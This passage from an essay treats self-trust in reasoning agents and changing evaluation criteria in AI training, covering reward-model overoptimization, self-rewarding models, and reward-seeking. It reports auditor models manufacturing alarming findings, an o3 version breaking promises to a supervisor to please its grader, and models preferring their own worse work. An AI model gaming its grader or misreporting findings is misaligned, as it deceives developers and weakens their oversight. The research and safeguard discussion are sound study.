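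An agent can't justify even the first step, from T₀ to T₁, by its own proofs. If T₀ could prove that everything T₁ proves is true, it would also prove its own soundness, since T₁ contains T₀. But people who believe what T₀ proves have a good reason to believe the reflection principle for T₀, because it would be odd to accept every theorem and doubt that the theorems are true. They can weigh this reason before they adopt T₁, so the step still counts as a revision in the sense used here.

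### The procrastination paradox

An agent that trusted its own proof system completely could also put off its goal forever. Suppose its only goal is for someone to press a certain button eventually, and it may take any action it can prove will lead to this. On the first day, it considers leaving the job to the next day's version of itself. That version will also act only if it has a proof that someone will press the button, and the agent trusts such proofs. So it concludes that someone will press the button, and waits. Each later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

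Fallenstein found a partial solution, called parametric polymorphism, in which the agent and its successor share axioms. The system has a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number. Under its special axioms, if κ is greater than 0 and the system proves a statement about κ, then that statement is true of κ − 1. Suppose each agent approves a plan only if it can prove that nothing will go wrong for κ steps. An agent handing over to a successor with the same rule can infer that nothing will go wrong for the successor's first κ − 1 steps. If it can also show that the one-step handover is safe, it has shown that nothing will go wrong for κ steps, as its rule requires.

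We can check from outside the system that these axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they require nothing. If they are true when κ is 5, then everything the system proves about κ is true of 5, and that is all they require when κ is 6. The same argument takes us from any number to the next.

The agent can't prove that κ is greater than 0. This prevents procrastination, because an agent that has to get the button pressed within κ steps can't show that any time remains for a successor to press it. But it also means the agent never proves that it will be safe for even one step. Only someone outside the system, who knows that κ could be any number, can conclude that the agent will be safe.

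### Trust in later probabilities

In 2013, Paul Christiano and others proposed replacing proofs with probabilities. Such a system can hold almost exactly correct beliefs about its own probabilities without contradiction. But Fallenstein and Soares report that it is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that assigns a probability to every mathematical statement and updates the probabilities daily while a theorem prover runs in the background. We can think of the probabilities as prices in a betting market. The reasoner must set them so that no trader with a practical strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

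Reasoners that meet this requirement, called logical inductors, expect their later beliefs to be better than their present ones, but they can't predict in which direction their beliefs will change. A detective who gives Miss Scarlet a 30 percent chance of being the murderer can't also expect tomorrow's evidence to raise it, on average, to 50. Logical inductors come to treat the results of further thinking in the same way.

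The self-trust theorem goes further. It shows that if a logical inductor supposes it will give φ a probability above 0.9 on some later day, its present probability for φ, given that supposition, is at least about 0.9. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the corresponding property in the deductive setting would be □φ → φ, which Löb's theorem rules out.

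The word "about" is essential because of sentences like G, which states "on that later day, the probability of G will be below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, G is false, so anyone who supposes this should give G a probability of 0, not 0.5. The theorem avoids this contradiction by making the threshold gradual, so that the supposition counts fully only if the later probability is clearly above 0.5, and partly if it is just above. In the long run, a logical inductor keeps its probability for G so close to 0.5 that cases clearly above 0.5 hardly matter.

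This result is the most convincing of the ways around Löb's theorem, because the reasoner can trust its later conclusions without knowing what they will be. But it holds only in the limit, as the number of days grows, so it guarantees nothing about any particular day. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. And a reasoner can have well-calibrated beliefs about mathematics and still choose its successors badly.

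*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, so it doesn't depend on an exact proof. It still finds that an AI can't in general work out the value of a proposed change to its own program.

### Agents that compare expected payoffs

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) drops the requirement of proof. Its agents choose whatever has the highest expected utility, and Löb's theorem does not apply to this kind of reasoning. In the paper, an agent's properties "tile" if the agent has no motive to change them, so the properties repeat over time as tiles repeat across a floor. Tiling is the practical counterpart of Lewis's immodest methods, which recommend themselves.

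Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses a plan for every situation it could face, all at once. If payoffs depend only on how the agent behaves, and not on how it reaches its decisions, then for any plan that includes self-modification, another plan without it produces the same outward behavior and therefore the same payoff. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But such an agent violates the Vingean principle, because it has already made all its successor's decisions.

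A more realistic agent makes one decision at a time, and this can lead it to a worse outcome. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first choice before the second. It knows it will get $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a three in four chance that its other choice is red, then red is worth $3.75 to it and green only $2.50. It may press red twice, when it would have done better to modify itself beforehand into an agent that presses green. Demski and colleagues can prove that such an agent has no motive to modify itself if they assume that it never falls into traps like this. They admit that this assumes too much of what they want to prove, since the agent then trusts itself only because it has assumed that its decisions are good.

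### A prover that replaces its own checker

A proof assistant called Milawa has replaced its own proof checker ten times without being blocked by Löb's theorem. Jared Davis built it for his doctorate, which he completed at the University of Texas in 2009. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Davis and Myreen (2015) describe how it works and how they later verified it.

Milawa starts with a simple checker that accepts only proofs written out in full. Suppose we have proved "A or B" and want "B or A". The checker has no rule for this, so the proof takes three lines:

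1. A or B (already proved).
2. Not-A or A (a basic rule allows this for any A).
3. B or A (the cut rule, which takes "A or B" and "not-A or C" to "B or C", with A in place of C).

Milawa could save a lot of space if the checker accepted the exchange of A and B as a single step. A command called *switch* lets the user install a new checker that does so, but only after proving what Davis calls a fidelity claim. Leaving out some details, it is this:

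If the new checker accepts x as a proof of φ, then there is a p that the original checker accepts as a proof of φ.

To prove the claim for this rule, Davis wrote a function that takes any full proof of "A or B" and adds the missing lines. He then proved that the function's output always has the right form, ends in "B or A", and passes the original checker. Once Milawa has this proof, it can accept the short step without ever running the function, because the proof establishes that the long version could be filled in.

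The second checker added 26 rules of this kind. The proof of its fidelity claim had to satisfy the original checker and took up 1.7 gigabytes. The second checker then checked the fidelity claim for the third, and so on up to the eleventh, which can carry out a series of automated proof-finding steps as one step. The table shows how long it took to check one moderately difficult theorem at some levels. Sizes are in millions of pairs, the basic unit of storage in the programming language Lisp.

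| Level | What it adds | Size of proof | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original checker | Too large to build | – |
| 2 | Simple logical rules | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 4 | Groundwork for handling lists of alternatives | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 7 | Full splitting into cases | 222 | 1,874 |
| 10 | Conditional rewriting | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | All remaining methods | 27 | 163 |

The attempt to build the proof at level 1 failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. At level 11, checking took less than three minutes.

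### Why Milawa escapes Löb's theorem

The fidelity claim is □_new φ → □φ, where □_new means acceptance by the new checker and □ means acceptance by the original. It doesn't imply that φ is true. Milawa never has to prove □φ → φ, the kind of statement Löb's theorem concerns. The new checker gives a conservative extension of the simplest kind, since it proves exactly what the original could have proved with enough time and memory. Every fidelity claim refers to the original checker rather than the previous one, so the standard can't loosen a little at each level.

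This doesn't quite solve the problem for Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent. If the agent built a successor in Milawa's way, it could prove that T would prove each of the successor's actions safe, but it could not conclude from this that the actions are safe. It could approve the successor only if it accepted provable safety in T as enough and left someone outside to decide whether to trust T's proofs.

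That outside judgment matters even for Milawa. Suppose we add to Peano arithmetic the axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it can't refute the new axiom, so the enlarged system is consistent too. But the enlarged system proves that every statement has a proof, so it would prove the fidelity claim for any checker, including one that accepts every statement. Consistency therefore isn't enough to make *switch* safe, because the logic must also never prove that a proof exists when none does.

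### Down to the machine code

Davis's dissertation reduced trust in Milawa's eleven levels to trust in its kernel, but, as ACL2's *Milawa* notes, at some level it simply assumed that the kernel was correct. Magnus Myreen and Davis later filled this gap with another proof assistant, HOL4. They proved three things:

- Milawa's logic is sound, so every formula it proves is true under a precise definition of what the formulas mean.
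- The kernel, which is 1,700 lines of Lisp, follows that logic.
- Jitawa, a system they wrote to run Lisp programs, runs the kernel correctly.

The first of these prevents the kind of failure just described. The third is necessary because a fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, while a computer runs machine code. If the two differed, Milawa could prove one checker trustworthy and install another. Jitawa translates each new checker into machine code while Milawa is running, so the proof had to cover the translator as well.

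Together these results prove that, for any input, Milawa running on Jitawa either stops with an error message or prints only true formulas. A program that always stopped with an error message would also satisfy this theorem, so Davis and Myreen ran Milawa through all its replacements. The run took five days and finished without an error.

While proving this, they found two small bugs in the kernel, which many careful people had read. Neither seems to have allowed a false proof. They also note that a determined skeptic could still doubt HOL4, their model of the processor, the operating system, and whether their definitions capture what they intended. HOL4's logic is also stronger than Milawa's, so the proof uses a stronger system to verify a weaker one, as with T₁ and T₀. The project took about four years of work, although Milawa is much simpler than the proof assistants that most mathematicians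 use.

### A fixed notion of correctness

Davis and Myreen remark that installing a checker that accepts no proofs at all would be perfectly safe, though useless. Its fidelity claim is trivially true. The test guarantees that a replacement accepts nothing that the original checker would have had to reject, but people must still decide whether the replacement is any better.

This test would have allowed some of mathematicians' own changes and blocked others, regardless of merit. Replacing classical arithmetic with Brouwer's would have passed, because Brouwer's permits fewer proofs and adds no theorems. Adopting the axiom of choice would have failed, because the Banach–Tarski theorem can't be proved without it. The test could not have favored Weierstrass's definition of a limit over Newton's vanishing increments, because nobody had written down the old rules precisely enough to compare.

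The other results also take the standard for granted. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent does not evaluate whether its idea of safety is good, and a logical inductor relies throughout on the axioms behind its theorem prover. An agent with a harmful goal can satisfy the assumptions of a tiling theorem as easily as one with a good goal, and would then have no motive to change. Demski and colleagues treat the choice of goal as a separate problem, which depends on whether people would have reason to wish they had built the AI differently.

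## AI systems with changing evaluation criteria

Milawa measures every new checker against its original one, which has explicit rules. Developers who train language models rarely have such a fixed standard, because nobody can write down complete rules for a good summary or for honest advice. They rely on an evaluator that scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

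Evaluators come in several forms. A reward model is a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Its criteria are spread across its numerical weights, where nobody can read them. A rubric is a written list of criteria. One in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) gives an answer one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and so on up to five. A language model can judge answers by applying such a rubric. Its scores depend on its weights as well as the rubric, so they can change even if the rubric doesn't. An automatic checker is a program, such as a set of software tests or Lean's kernel.

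Developers can change the criteria by retraining a reward model on new feedback or by rewriting a rubric. Training a model that grades itself can also change them, because it alters the weights the model grades with. When a model learns to exploit a fixed evaluator, a high score is no longer good evidence of a good answer, but the criteria are the same. Exploitation is therefore neither revision nor drift in the sense used here, though it often gives developers a reason to revise the criteria.

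### Exploiting a fixed reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how exploitation of a reward model grows as answers are optimized harder against it. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" score as the truth. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimized answers for the proxy score and recorded how the gold score changed.

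One way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, where a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n puts more pressure on the proxy. Gao and his colleagues expressed this pressure as a distance d between the selected answers and the model's usual ones, with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. If the average gold score starts at zero, it follows the formula

R = d(α − βd)

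where α sets the initial rate of improvement and β how quickly it fades. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are made-up values.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, choosing from 60,000 answers is hardly better than choosing from four, although the proxy score rises throughout the table. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

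Random errors in the proxy could slow the improvement but would not normally reverse it. Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher well after the extra length stops helping. Abel explained the failures of the old calculus in much the same way.

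Reinforcement learning adjusts the model itself instead of choosing among its answers. The formula is then R = d(α − β ln d), and R again rises and then falls as d increases. Some later methods train a model directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods.

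### Retraining on new feedback

The obvious remedy is to collect more feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much this can help if people give all the feedback in advance. They assume that the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a distance of at most d, the improvement over an average answer is at most

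σ√(2 min{d², ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and they carry no information about any others. Even someone who knew exactly how good those 2M answers were could do no better than pick the best relevant one, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

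Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, although ln M fit almost as well for the smallest proxy. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40 percent.

All of those comparisons were between answers from the original model. Developers can instead stop partway through training, ask people to judge the model's current answers, and train a new reward model on those judgments. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect for reinforcement learning. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, again made-up values, a single reward model gives a peak gold score of about 1.8 at d = 4.5, and the score falls to 1.3 by d = 8. If developers replace the reward model at d = 4, each half of the run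 adds about 1.8, for a total of 3.6.

This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues left both assumptions for others to test. But it shows why fresh feedback can be much more useful than the same amount of old feedback, because people judge the unfamiliar answers that the old reward model was scoring inaccurately.

Retraining a reward model on new human judgments doesn't always change the standard. If people judge as they did before, the new model only follows their standard more closely. If they have become more lenient, it will learn the leniency too. Developers can't tell which has happened by inspecting the model's weights.

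### When people rewrite the criteria

People's standards change as they grade, which Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024) call criteria drift. *Who Validates the Validators?* describes EvalGen, a tool they built to help people write grading criteria and turn them into automatic evaluators. They found that people need criteria to grade outputs, but that grading also helps people work out what their criteria are. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs people had seen, so people could not have written them all down in advance.

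A change in evaluation criteria can be revision in the sense used here, or it can be drift. Suppose a doctor grading summaries of drug trials starts by asking for brevity. She then reads a very brief summary that leaves out a serious side effect, and adds a rule about omissions. She has used her judgment of a particular case to correct a general rule, as Goodman described, and anyone who held the old rule could follow her reason. If she instead became lenient because she was tired of failing summaries, that would be drift. In both cases her earlier and later grades reflect different standards, so a comparison between two models could depend on which one she graded first. Regrading the old summaries would avoid this problem and show her what the new rule changed.

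In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) revised their evaluator after a model exploited it. They were training Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and find out whether they had hidden bad behaviors. Their first reward depended on how concerning the auditor's findings were, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming ones. For the second, they planted a hidden behavior in the model being audited and used an all-or-nothing reward. The auditor then learned to announce conclusions it had not established.

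They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model. They also used models with nothing planted for half of the training cases, because without them the auditor made too many false accusations. The new auditor scored 72.7 for the quality of its audits, compared with 68.0 for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 99.6 for avoiding false accusations. The realism of its investigations rose from 4.6 to 14.0, although the reward did not target realism.

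The higher scores alone would not justify the change, since Rosu and Wang chose the measures themselves. The transcripts are better evidence, because they show the earlier auditors pressuring models into confessing. Anyone who had approved the original rewards could read those transcripts and see that auditing was not meant to work this way. The new auditor also did well on AuditBench, a separate test using models whose hidden behaviors come from training rather than planted instructions.

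### Models that grade themselves

An AI system has more control over its criteria if it is its own judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had a model write several answers to each prompt and score them. They trained it to prefer its higher-scoring answers and repeated the process with the new version. After three rounds, their version of Llama 2 outranked several leading models of the time, including Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard judged by another language model. Their model had also become a better judge. Yuan and colleagues argued that people's judgments could eventually hold models back, and that a frozen reward model can't improve along with the model it trains.

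Later researchers tried to make a model's judging improve along with its answers. In Meta-Rewarding, described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), one model writes answers, judges them, and then judges its own judgments. Training improves both the answers and the judging, and it includes a correction for judges' tendency to favor long answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model grade each step of its reasoning separately, because earlier self-rewarding methods had done poorly on mathematics. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models* reports that self-rewarding works better when a model's different ways of scoring an answer agree.

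These additional checks all use the same model, so they are likely to share its mistakes. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among Wiedijk's 17 proof assistants.

Training can go wrong when a model rewards its own answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyzes a version in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it, so training shifts probability toward answers the model already favors. For example, if there are two possible answers and each round of training squares the odds between them, the favored answer becomes more likely every round.

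| Chance of the right answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that favors the right answer | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| Model that favors the wrong answer | 40% | 31% | 16% | 4% |

Both models become more confident, and each improves by its own measure. This kind of training can bring out knowledge a model already has, but it can't correct a model that favors the wrong answer.

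In a small experiment, Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, removed the rubric altogether. He trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from Alibaba, on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself. After each answer, the model gave itself a reward from 0 to 9, with no instructions about what deserved a high score. The rating itself earned a reward only for being a valid number, so training did not directly encourage generous ratings. Zhong ran this 60 times with the same prompts in the same order, and each run used one of two ways of asking for the rating.

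The 60 runs all ended up different. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5. Afterwards, some versions claimed to be other models, one claimed to be a guardian angel of China, and some produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. One rated its own answer "a full Band 10/10". Many claimed to have feelings, although Zhong found that a lot of these answered yes to almost any question. He calls the work a toy project, and larger models with a rubric may well behave differently. Still, this is close to pure drift, because the runs should have ended up more alike if the model had been improving by some standard it already had.

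Current models are not reliable judges of their own work either. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks its staff do, such as graphic design and planning research, and holds them to the standards it expects of people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met those standards. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. Elga's argument that no method can coherently recommend a rival doesn't cover this case, because a model can consistently apply a good standard and still find that someone else's report is better. The models' preference was therefore a mistake, and if developers used such a model to grade its own training, it would learn from mistaken grades.

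### Traits that spread without being rewarded

A model's habits can change during training even if the evaluator stays the same and nobody exploits it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes a trait. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in the trait's average = (covariance of the trait with fitness) / (average fitness)

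An answer's fitness is the factor by which training multiplies its probability, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and it sounds certain in 60 percent of the correct answers and 40 percent of the incorrect ones, or 50 percent overall. Training then doubles the weight of correct answers, so they make up two-thirds of the total, and the model sounds certain in ⅔ × 60 + ⅓ × 40 ≈ 53 percent of its answers. The Price equation gives the same increase, since the covariance of 0.05 divided by the average fitness of 1.5 is about 0.033. Sounding certain spread because it was more common among correct answers, although the evaluator never rewarded it.

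Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely matched how traits changed in real language models during reinforcement learning. If a model also acts as a judge, one of these traits could be leniency. The model's standard could then drift without any deliberate change by people or by the model itself.

Perhaps the most worrying trait that could spread this way is reward-seeking, working out what the evaluator rewards and doing that, whatever the developers intended. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A habit that helps with one kind of task is reinforced only on that kind of task, whereas reward-seeking can help on any task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organizations, offers a way to measure the pressures that make a trait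 more or less common. It similarly predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect, because a model that does what the grader rewards and one that does what its developers want behave identically as long as the two agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader:

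1. Take two copies of the same model.
2. Train one on invented documents which say that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty.
3. Train the other on documents that say the reverse.
4. Give both a task they can finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor, and compare how often they break it.

The researchers used training to teach the model what the grader rewards instead of telling it, because a capable model might not believe the claim or might realize it was being tested. The models came from early and late in a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

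| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, even when it believed that OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite. On 14 coding tests, versions from later in the run also tended to side more with the grader on style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the models' preferences changed much less over the run. This suggests that training had made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, though the strength of the trend varied between tests.

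In the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) reported trying to repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after similar training, and not finding the effect. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the original finding, but it does mean that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

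A developer who improves a rubric might be pleased that a reward-seeking model adapts to it immediately, but the model would adapt to a worse rubric just as readily. Cauchy's successors could have rejected a bad definition of a limit because they had theorems and examples to test it against, whereas a pure reward-seeker would adopt it as soon as it knew the definition had changed.

### Training against a proof checker

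A developer can also train a model to write formal proofs by rewarding it whenever Lean's kernel accepts one. The model can't loosen the kernel's rules, but that alone doesn't explain why this kind of training is safer. The models in Gao's experiments couldn't change the proxy reward model either, but optimizing against it eventually made their answers worse.

The kernel has an advantage over a reward model because it is meant to accept only valid proofs. It applies the same rules to every proof, however strange, whereas a reward model's high score is a prediction that becomes less reliable as answers become less familiar. A proof the kernel accepts on the 60,000th attempt at a theorem is as good as one it accepts on the first, so more optimization produces more proofs without making them less reliable. The exception is when the kernel has a bug, which training could in principle reward a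 model for finding.

The developer also has to choose in advance which statement the model must prove. If the model can choose, it may earn the reward most easily by proving something trivial. Training also wouldn't penalize the model for writing an explanation that doesn't match its proof, as happens in parts of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper.

Even with a sound kernel and a fixed statement, the reward measures only correctness, so Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the much shorter rewrite would score the same. Developers who want a model to write proofs that people can follow need a second evaluator, which will probably have to be a rubric, a reward model or another language model.

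## Do the lessons carry over to AI?

Developers who change how they score a model would like to know whether the experience of mathematicians can guide them. The argument that it can has four premises:

1. Mathematicians' revisions of their standard of proof were mostly improvements.
2. Identifiable practices made them improvements.
3. Developers can build the same practices into AI systems.
4. The criteria that AI systems revise are enough like standards of proof.

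If all four premises hold, an AI system that follows these practices should usually change its criteria for the better. None of the premises is simply true or false, and the last is the weakest.

### Few cases, chosen with hindsight

The changes to calculus, set theory, computer-assisted proof and proof assistants all did reasonably well on the four working tests, and Zariski and Weil repaired the damage in algebraic geometry. But these are only five cases. Even if a third of all changes of standard made things worse, five picked at random would all go well about 13 percent of the time, since (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.13. These five were not picked at random, because whoever chooses the cases already knows how they turned out and is unlikely to propose a field whose standards collapsed as a model for AI.

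The best reply is to look at how particular errors came to light rather than count cases. Anyone who evaluates Abel's series at x = π gets 0, whatever other episodes a historian includes. Such examples show that people can correct a standard from within, but not how often they succeed.

Even if most revisions are improvements, this gives little assurance about AI. Mathematicians have made a handful of major changes in two centuries, while developers may replace an evaluator several times in one training run. If each replacement has a 95 percent chance of being an improvement, the chance that 20 in a row are all improvements is only 36 percent. Developers should therefore care less about the success rate than about whether anyone can notice a bad change and undo it.

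### Did the practices make the difference?

Five practices recur in the historical cases. For each one, the table gives a case where it helped and a change that went well without it.

| Practice | Where it helped | What went well without it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping old results as a test | Calculus | None of the five |
| Recording what depends on a new rule | Axiom of choice | Calculus |
| Independent checkers | Four-color theorem | Axiom of choice, which no check of proofs could settle |
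| A small fixed core | Kepler conjecture | Every revision before computers |
| Slow adoption | Axiom of choice | Lean's repairs in 2026 |

Only the first practice appears in every success, and it may be more a result of good revision than a cause. Perhaps the successes are due mostly to mathematics itself, where a bad standard of proof tends to produce a contradiction or a counterexample sooner or later, whatever habits its users have. The Italian geometers are the best evidence that habits matter too, because they worked on the same kind of subject but had few outsiders checking their work, and they went wrong for decades.

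*Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) also provides some direct evidence. It describes how mathematicians came to accept large computer proofs once authors published code that others could rerun, confined the calculations to clearly stated lemmas, and supplied extra data for checking the results. These practices addressed critics' complaints, so mathematicians probably didn't accept the proofs just because they had grown used to computers.

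### The counterparts in an AI system

For an AI developer, the equivalent of old results would be a set of cases whose verdicts people have already confirmed. Developers would run a new rubric or reward model on this set before adopting it, and someone would have to explain every verdict that changed. Some changes would be welcome, because some old verdicts are wrong. If the new evaluator gets 1,000 such cases right, its error rate on similar cases is probably below 0.3 percent, since an evaluator with that error rate would have only a 5 percent chance of a perfect score. But a perfect score doesn't show that the evaluator can judge unfamiliar cases. For example, someone who tested Cauchy's theorem only on power series would have found no exception. The test is also unreliable if the model has trained on the set or can recognize it, so developers need to keep some cases secret and keep adding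 new ones from the model's latest answers.

Developers can record what depends on a new rule by logging which version of the evaluator scored each training batch and saving a copy of the model before every change. If a rule turns out to be bad, they can restore an earlier copy, but they can't remove only that rule's effects, because training spreads them across all the model's weights. In Lean, by contrast, changing a definition shows which proofs relied on it. Restoring an earlier copy of the model also doesn't undo effects outside the system, such as changes in users' opinions.

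In AI, the equivalent of independent checkers would be several evaluators scoring the same answers. But copies of one model may make the same mistakes. The table shows how much shared mistakes matter when three evaluators are each wrong in 10 percent of cases and the majority decides.

| How the judges' errors are related | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 2.8% |
| All three share half of their errors | 5.8% |
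| Identical, as with copies | 10% |

In the middle row, adding more judges of the same kind would never bring the rate below 5 percent. Different models probably share some errors, since they learn from much of the same text. Checkers can also bias one another. Klowden and Tao describe a project Tao helped start, in which people used AI tools to search for existing work on open problems and posted the findings on a website. The tools then treated those posts as an authoritative source, which made it harder to find anything new.

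Developers can combine checkers that work in different ways, such as a person, a program and a model. They can also plant known errors and count how often two checkers miss the same ones. This measures how independent the checkers are, at least for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

A small fixed core would consist of a few rules that the system can't change, enforced by ordinary software outside the model. The rules might say that only people can approve a new evaluator, and that the model can't edit its own logs. A bug in the software could defeat this, and so could a vague rule. The rule that lets a kernel go from "A and B" to "A" works the same way for every input, but a rule against manipulating users needs interpretation in every new situation. If the model does the interpreting, the core isn't really fixed. (Klowden and Tao mention that even mathematics has this weakness,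 since someone could subtly alter the definitions in a library such as Mathlib.)

A core may also be mistaken. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that training an AI to be more aligned with people can suppress or distort its philosophical reasoning, because that reasoning might lead the AI away from their values. An AI trained never to question its core would probably not tell anyone if the core was wrong. It seems best to limit the core to permissions and records, which software can enforce, and to leave judgments of quality open to revision.

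Developers could adopt a new evaluator slowly by running it alongside the old one for a trial period and retiring the old one only if nobody found a serious fault in the new one. But AI may change too fast for this. Nobody found Kempe's mistake for 11 years, and a company that waits even a few months may fall behind its competitors. Klowden and Tao think the mathematical literature used to grow slowly enough for mathematicians to correct their shared sense of which results mattered. They expect mass-produced results to need more deliberate attention.

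The best reply is that people find errors by looking for them, and AI lets them look much faster. In the summer of 2026, it took only weeks to find several bugs in Lean's kernel. A trial period could therefore end after a set number of serious attempts to break the evaluator, rather than on a fixed date. This works well if a machine can recognize a successful attack, as it can when the attack produces a proof of a contradiction. If only people can tell whether an answer is bad, the trial can go only as fast as they can read the answers.

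### A learner that searches for mistakes

Referees mostly read papers by authors who believe their own proofs, whereas training reinforces whichever of a model's answers score highest. Suppose a checker overrates one answer in a thousand and gives those answers its top scores. A single answer then has a 0.1 percent chance of being overrated. But if a developer picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers, the chance that an overrated one will be picked is 63 percent. A checker that would be excellent for a journal could therefore be nearly useless for training.

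An exact checker such as Lean's kernel avoids most of this problem, but few criteria can be made exact. Another solution is to search less hard. A quantilizer starts with a range of answers that are safe on the whole, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from, say, the top tenth. If one answer in a thousand is bad, at most one in a hundred of the top tenth can be bad, even if every bad answer ranks near the top. But the quantilizer seldom picks the best answer. Developers who want the highest possible performance may not accept that, and for them this objection is still serious.

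### Judgments that no counterexample can refute

In 2011 the mathematician Edward Nelson claimed that the usual axioms of arithmetic were inconsistent. Hardly anyone else believed this. Klowden and Tao recount that the dispute ended when others pointed out a subtle flaw in his argument and he withdrew the claim. Nelson and his critics could agree about a single step even though they disagreed about the foundations of mathematics.

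Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, explains in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* why ethics is different. People can check a forecast once the date arrives, and they can try out an argument about a technology's safety on less dangerous examples. They have no similar test for whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments. They could find out whether opinions converge, but not whether the shared opinion is right. Carlsmith also suspects that there may be no single correct way to extend moral concepts to new cases. He thinks all rational beings are more likely to converge on similar mathematics than on similar ethics, and that the human way of doing ethics may be peculiar to humans. If so, an AI could reason without mistakes and still arrive at criteria that people would reject.

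A system that can revise its goals may also be drawn toward goals that are easier to reach. Petersen (2020) calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, in *Machines learning values*. People do it when they can't reach some grapes and decide they never wanted them. A mathematical community does something similar if it loosens its standard to get more theorems, but the problem can come to light when one of those theorems turns out to be false.

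One way to resist this is to keep the goal fixed and let the system revise only its beliefs about what the goal requires. Petersen discusses an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI has to realize whatever values are described in a sealed envelope. The AI can improve its guesses about those values but can't change the values themselves. Petersen prefers a system that adjusts its goals and beliefs until they fit together as well as possible, and in which any goal or belief can be revised. This is close to Goodman's account of rules and verdicts and has the same weakness, since goals and beliefs can fit together and still be bad.

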